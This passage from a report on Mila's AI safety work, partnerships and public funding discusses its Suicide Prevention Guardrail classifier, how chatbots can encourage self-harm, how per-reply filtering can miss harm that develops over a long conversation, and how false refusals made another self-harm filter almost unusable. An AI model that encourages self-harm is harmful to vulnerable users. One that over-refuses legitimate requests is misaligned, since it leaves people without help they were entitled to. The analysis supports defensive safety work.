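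#### The AI Safety Studio

The AI Safety Studio works on a more immediate danger, chatbots that encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves. Mila (2025) announced the studio on 10 October 2025. Its head, Simona Gandrabur, had joined Mila that summer and proposed the focus on mental health. The "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", presumably CAISI, funded the studio, but Mila did not state the amount or the number of staff. The studio planned to build filters, test chatbots over long conversations and research how to align models with human values.

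Mila keeps its filters separate from the chatbot because a chatbot's built-in protections tend to weaken over long use. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* explains that the filters can check a user's message before the chatbot receives it and the reply before the user sees it, then block, reword or redirect the exchange.

In March 2026 Mila held a national hackathon on the problem, and in June it signed the partnership with ROOST at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The first product, Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail, came out in a test version on 9 July. It is a small language model that classifies a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. It can run on an ordinary computer at very low cost, and anyone can download and adapt it.

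ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports two main tests. On 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training, the filter scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of harmful replies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, it caught about 89% of the harmful ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the synthetic test examples presumably resembled the synthetic training data. ROOST also says the filter consistently caught more suicide assistance than general-purpose filters.

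Neither test measures how the filter performs on real conversations, where false alarms could be a serious problem. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful reply. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* describes a similar problem with another self-harm filter, whose performance fell so sharply in real use that false refusals made it almost unusable.

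The filter also checks one reply at a time, but some of the worst cases develop over months. Gandrabur told BetaKit that the biggest challenge was finding real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*). This version would miss a reply that looks harmless on its own but may be dangerous at the end of such a conversation.

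Mila gave itself a year to launch filters that would detect dangerous exchanges and direct users to help. It released the detector in nine months, but a version that suggests safer replies is still to come. In its announcement, Mila (2026) overstated the tool's effect by saying it "prevents" chatbots from encouraging suicide. Further down, it said more accurately that the tool helps to detect and flag harmful replies. Gandrabur called the release "not a finished answer".

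### Voluntary work and binding rules

Voluntary efforts can make binding rules look less necessary. A minister can point to a safety institute, and a company to an ethics review, without accepting a new legal duty. Mila is particularly open to this criticism because governments fund it and it advises organisations that deploy AI.

Mila has also supported legislation, and in 2023 it circulated a letter in support of AIDA. Bengio told Dawn (2023) that there had to be rules "followed by all companies". More recently, Mila published a brief by Helen Hayes, a Mila policy fellow, setting out her own proposal that Parliament require chatbot companies to design for safety, protect children's privacy and answer to an independent regulator.

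This is a good answer to anyone who suspects Mila of trying to prevent regulation, but the companies with the most dangerous chatbots may be the least likely to install a voluntary filter. Bill C-34 could change that by requiring major chatbot companies to reduce harmful content. The companies could still build their own filters, so Mila would need to show that its guardrail works on real conversations.

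## Working with companies and allied countries

Pisano also wants Canada to build AI itself. When the federal government published its AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026, she said in Mila's response that it would let the country use its strengths "while building technology that reflects our values and serves our collective interests". She called talent "the core of the entire AI ecosystem" in an interview the next day for BetaKit's article *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. She said Mila wanted to keep researchers in Canada, give them the resources to work, and produce innovations with social and economic effects.

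Pisano seems to reason that keeping researchers helps a country build companies, and that those companies give it influence over AI. A country that trains researchers and then loses them has paid for another country's AI industry, and has to accept that industry's products as they are. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* recounts how Canada lost students and professors to American companies once machine learning had proved its worth, and how universities and business executives then lobbied for what became the 2017 strategy.

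The Government of Canada made a fuller argument in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the formal title of AI for All. Much of it concerned AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run and choose AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, and Canadian companies store sensitive data where other countries' laws apply. The government plans to build key systems in Canada where it can, and otherwise to work with allies or buy them. Even the public supercomputer it has promised will need foreign chips, so Canada can only reduce its dependence.

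This is the reason for working with other middle powers, which can't match the United States or China alone but could pool research, computing power and government purchasing. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for this purpose in February 2026. Pisano had spent much of the previous year on similar diplomacy. According to Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025), she visited France several times and joined a Vatican working group on AI and humankind. In April, Mila (2026) announced a memorandum with Sweden's RISE institute on AI for forestry, mining and energy. The Mila news page also lists partnerships with Germany's DFKI in September and France's Inria in October.

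Pisano's argument is stronger as a case for keeping expertise in Canada than for backing particular companies. Canada can have a say without its own AI companies, because it can set rules for any system sold in its market, and a Canadian company could build harmful AI as easily as a foreign one. But regulators need people who understand the systems, and a government that depends on a few foreign suppliers may hesitate to fine them.

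### What industry partners get

Mila's partners pay an annual fee, but the institute does not appear to publish the amount. According to Mila's *Partnerships*, partners can recruit from about 900 master's, doctoral and postdoctoral students, use a shared workspace, attend scientific events and get help with research projects from professors or Mila's applied team.

Partner companies can pay extra for projects. In the Impulse programme for start-ups, Mila charged existing partners $9,800 for a doctoral student's help, 20 hours a week for 15 weeks. Public money covered nearly 67% of each project's total cost of about $30,000.

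The contract determines who owns the results. Under an older, undated policy, Mila generally refused exclusive deals, took out no patents and put its code and ideas in the public domain. Internships can work differently. Some go through Mitacs, an organisation that places student researchers in companies and has an agreement with Mila to speed up the process. McGill University's *Terms and Conditions for Mitacs Accelerate Internships and Mitacs Elevate Fellowships* (2024) give the company most of the intellectual property from such an internship unless the parties negotiate something else. These terms can apply to Mila students enrolled at McGill.

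Mila also has rules of conduct to protect its researchers' independence. Partners must respect academic freedom, disclose conflicts of interest in advance and avoid aggressive recruiting or sales pitches. They must make their scientific publications free to read within 12 months. The latest version adds a clause on research security (Mila, 2025). The rules specify penalties for harassment and similar misconduct, including expulsion without a refund, but not for breaches of these research principles.

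The 12 months also start at publication, so a partner that never publishes isn't in breach. And a partner can influence which questions researchers choose without breaking any rule. In its older policy, Mila told companies that it could "orient our research" towards obstacles they faced. On another older page, Mila reported that a third of its researchers' papers since 2018 had co-authors from industry partners. Such influence may do no harm, since companies often have interesting problems.

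### The Venture Scientist Fund

In January 2026, Mila launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture capital firm. The fund is Mila's most ambitious attempt to turn research into companies. The partners aim to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 start-ups that grow out of Canadian research. BetaKit puts the target at C$125 million, but at late-2025 exchange rates it would be about C$140 million. The government described it in AI for All as "a US$100 million" fund, although BetaKit reported the same week that the partners were still aiming to raise the money.

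Spread evenly, US$100 million would give each of 55 companies about US$1.8 million, before fees. That could pay a small team for a year or two. But the government says nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country, and it blames the pull of American customers and capital. A small early investment does little to counter either. Ottawa's planned $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund targets the later stage, when companies need much larger sums. Without the growth fund, the Venture Scientist Fund could still create plenty of companies, but many would probably leave.

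### Mozilla, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi lab

Three of Mila's recent agreements show how much its partners vary.

| | Mozilla | Cohere | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | US maker of the Firefox browser, with a non-profit parent | Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments | Applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi state research council |
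| Purpose | Open-source AI, starting with portable memory for AI agents | Testing how well AI handles Quebec French and its cultural context | A corporate laboratory inside Mila |
| Money | $1 million to start, plus engineering help | Apparently undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Stated safeguards | Open-source results | Presumably Mila's general rules | Mila's "standard private terms and conditions" |

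The Mozilla project addresses the difficulty of switching chatbots. Pisano explained in BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools* that people who switch lose everything the old chatbot had stored about them. A tool that moved this memory between providers would make switching easier, but only if the providers let users export their data.

The partnership with Mozilla makes Canada more sovereign because the partners plan to release the software openly, and no supplier can easily withdraw code that anyone may copy. It does not keep the work under Canadian control, since Mozilla is based in San Francisco. In Mozilla's announcement, Pisano said, "Open, trustworthy AI isn't a compromise on ambition. It's the higher bar." Her claim is plausible for portable memory, which users would want anyway, but less convincing as a general rule, since COVI had to delay its warnings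 to protect privacy. The partnership's initial funding is less than 2% of Mila's annual revenue.

Cohere fits Pisano's argument best because it is Canadian and one of the companies the government wants to promote. Mila (2026) announced on 27 May that the two organizations planned to enter into a research collaboration. This would serve the public interest, because a model trained mostly on English or European French may miss a good deal in Quebec.

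But Cohere would be helping to develop tests for the kind of product it sells. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* notes that the company's Montreal office is inside Mila, and in an earlier Mila announcement Pisano called Cohere "a global force in AI". If Quebec ever used the tests to choose a supplier, Mila would have to show that they did not favour Cohere. Publishing the tests and running them on rival models would help considerably to show this.

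#### The case against the TII lab

Mila (2025) announced the TII agreement on 21 November 2025, during Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to the United Arab Emirates. Pisano named language models, sustainable energy, robotics and AI safety as shared interests and said the partnership would prepare both sides "for breakthroughs with global impact".

BetaKit's *UAE research institute to open lab within Mila* covers both the planned lab and the UAE's human rights record. Human Rights Watch has criticised the country's limits on free expression, association and assembly, and employers' control over migrant workers. Sudan has accused the UAE of complicity in genocide, which the UAE denies. When BetaKit asked Mila about the record, Frédéric Laurin, its senior director of partnerships, said the work would follow Mila's standard private terms, "ensuring alignment with our principles of governance,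 transparency, and responsible AI development".

Because the contract's terms are private, they can't reassure anyone about transparency. Laurin was also asked about the partner's government, but answered about the contract. TII's other research centres raise a more specific worry, because they work on autonomous robotics, directed energy and propulsion, all of which have military uses. Mila says it is putting in place measures against foreign interference in line with federal guidelines, but gives no details. The lab may do nothing more sensitive than ordinary language research, but outsiders have no way to check.

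The agreement is hard to reconcile with Pisano's later talk of technology that reflects Canadian values, though she was following the government's lead. In AI for All, the government calls for a coalition of "aligned democracies" but also lists the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among its AI partners. The UAE's promise to invest up to US$50 billion in Canada probably explains its inclusion better than shared values do.

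### The $434 million request and what Ottawa gave

Mila, Amii, the Vector Institute and CIFAR had asked for new federal money almost a year before AI for All. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, obtained the proposal they sent to Solomon in July 2025. It broke down as follows:

- $186 million to extend the research chairs programme to 2036
- $108 million to help businesses adopt AI and bring research to market
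- $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' start-ups
- $65 million for administration and operations

Their main argument was the one Pisano later gave BetaKit. They described an "unprecedented global war for AI talent", said xAI, MIT and ETH Zurich had taken Canadian professors, and warned that Canada would have no programme for recruiting more after March 2026. All four organisations declined to discuss the proposal with Hemmadi.

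The November 2025 budget did not include the money the three institutes had requested. Canada's AI strategy, AI for All, provided much of it seven months later. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* puts the strategy's total spending at $2.3 billion. The government promised to raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and to spend $130 million on commercialisation at the institutes, about 20% more than they had requested.

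Ottawa announced the number of chairs but not their total cost. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, put the cost of the first 40 or so at $88.5 million, or about $2.2 million each. Another 70 at that price would cost roughly $155 million, not far below the request, though the new chairs may have different terms. The government praised the Venture Scientist Fund but announced no money for it. Overall the institutes did well, and the strategy Pisano welcomed was partly a response to Mila's own request.

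### Public money and private gain

The critics mainly object that Canadians pay for the research and foreign companies profit from it. Colleret and Gingras, who study science and technology policy at the Université du Québec à Montréal, listed the 20 Mila researchers who held federal chairs in 2018-19. Seven also had ties to Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Samsung. Canadian start-ups have complained that multinationals crowd them out of partnerships with leading professors, according to The Logic's *Canada to weigh national security risks in funding research*.

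Joint posts can also keep people in Montreal. Larochelle, one of the seven, held a chair at Mila while working at Google, and he now leads Mila's scientific work. If the federal government had made him choose between the two in 2018, he might have chosen Google.

Brandusescu (2021), in *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada*, examined the wider pattern of federal AI funding. The Logic's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* reported her finding that most of $1.1 billion over 13 years had gone to companies and to academic projects closely linked to industry, while "we do not have any clear regulatory frameworks". *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025) argues that large technology companies influence how AI is governed even when governments write the rules. This argument is directly relevant to Pisano, who has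 called for regulation while running an institute that sells companies access to its researchers.

#### A small network

Colleret and Gingras also mapped who sat on the boards and advisory councils of Quebec's AI organisations in September 2019. Among the 88 people, Bengio had direct links to 77 and Boivin, Mila's chairman, to 37. Both belonged to the committee that advised Quebec on AI, and Mila had six people on it, more than any other organisation. The committee recommended $80 million for Mila. Colleret and Gingras concluded that the committee behaved "more like an interest group than an impartial panel of experts".

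The pattern has continued. In 2019, Inovia Capital had links to Mila and the committee, and its partner Patrick Pichette was among the ten best-connected people on the map. Hemmadi reported that in 2025 he joined the task force that advised the federal government on its new strategy. So did Joelle Pineau, who had held one of Mila's chairs while working for Facebook and was at Cohere by late 2025. The government then showcased Cohere and the Mila-Inovia fund in AI for All.

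None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. Montreal has a limited number of experts in the field, the task force had 28 members, and Ottawa also received more than 11,000 public submissions. Pisano was not among the ten best-connected people. But shared board seats make it harder to tell whether a recommendation reflects expertise or self-interest, and governments could have reduced this problem by having people with nothing to gain review the spending.

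Companies now pay a much larger share of Mila's funding than they did in 2018-19, which also gives them more influence. One of Colleret and Gingras's complaints is therefore out of date. They calculated that industry sponsorships and research contracts that year came to barely 3% of what governments gave Mila.

#### Where the benefits end up

Mila's best defence on intellectual property is its old policy of publishing everything. No company can claim exclusive rights to an idea in the public domain, and a Montreal start-up can use it as freely as Google can. Critics could reply that free ideas most benefit the companies with the most computing power and money, which are usually American. Mila also points out that about 70% of its 131 industry partnerships are with Canadian businesses, although that figure doesn't account for the size of each business.

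The best independent evidence covers the whole country and comes from the federal innovation department, ISED. Its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found that many Canadian companies sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that the buyers are mainly American companies. Holders of the federal chairs had successfully filed 68% of their intellectual property in other countries. That figure is weaker evidence that intellectual property is leaving Canada than it looks, because a Canadian owner may well file in the United States to protect sales there.

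Mila's industry partners were also less enthusiastic than those of the other institutes. In 2024-25, 76% of them said they were better equipped to develop or use AI, compared with 79% at Vector and 100% at Amii. Ten companies in ISED's survey, all of them Mila partners, reported no noticeable effect on their AI knowledge and skills. Amii focuses more on hands-on help for business, which may explain some of the gap.

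Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. The country was adding researchers, but other countries added them faster. The programme may still have persuaded some to stay, since 61% of the chair holders who answered the department's survey had considered a research post abroad. But the survey only reached people who had accepted a chair, not those who turned Canada down.

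There is less evidence on whether students stay in Canada, although keeping them is central to Pisano's argument. The chairs at all three institutes supervised 310 graduates in 2023-24, but the department did not report how many stayed. Mila counts internships, including more than 60 in industry in a recent year, but these counts don't show where the students later took jobs.
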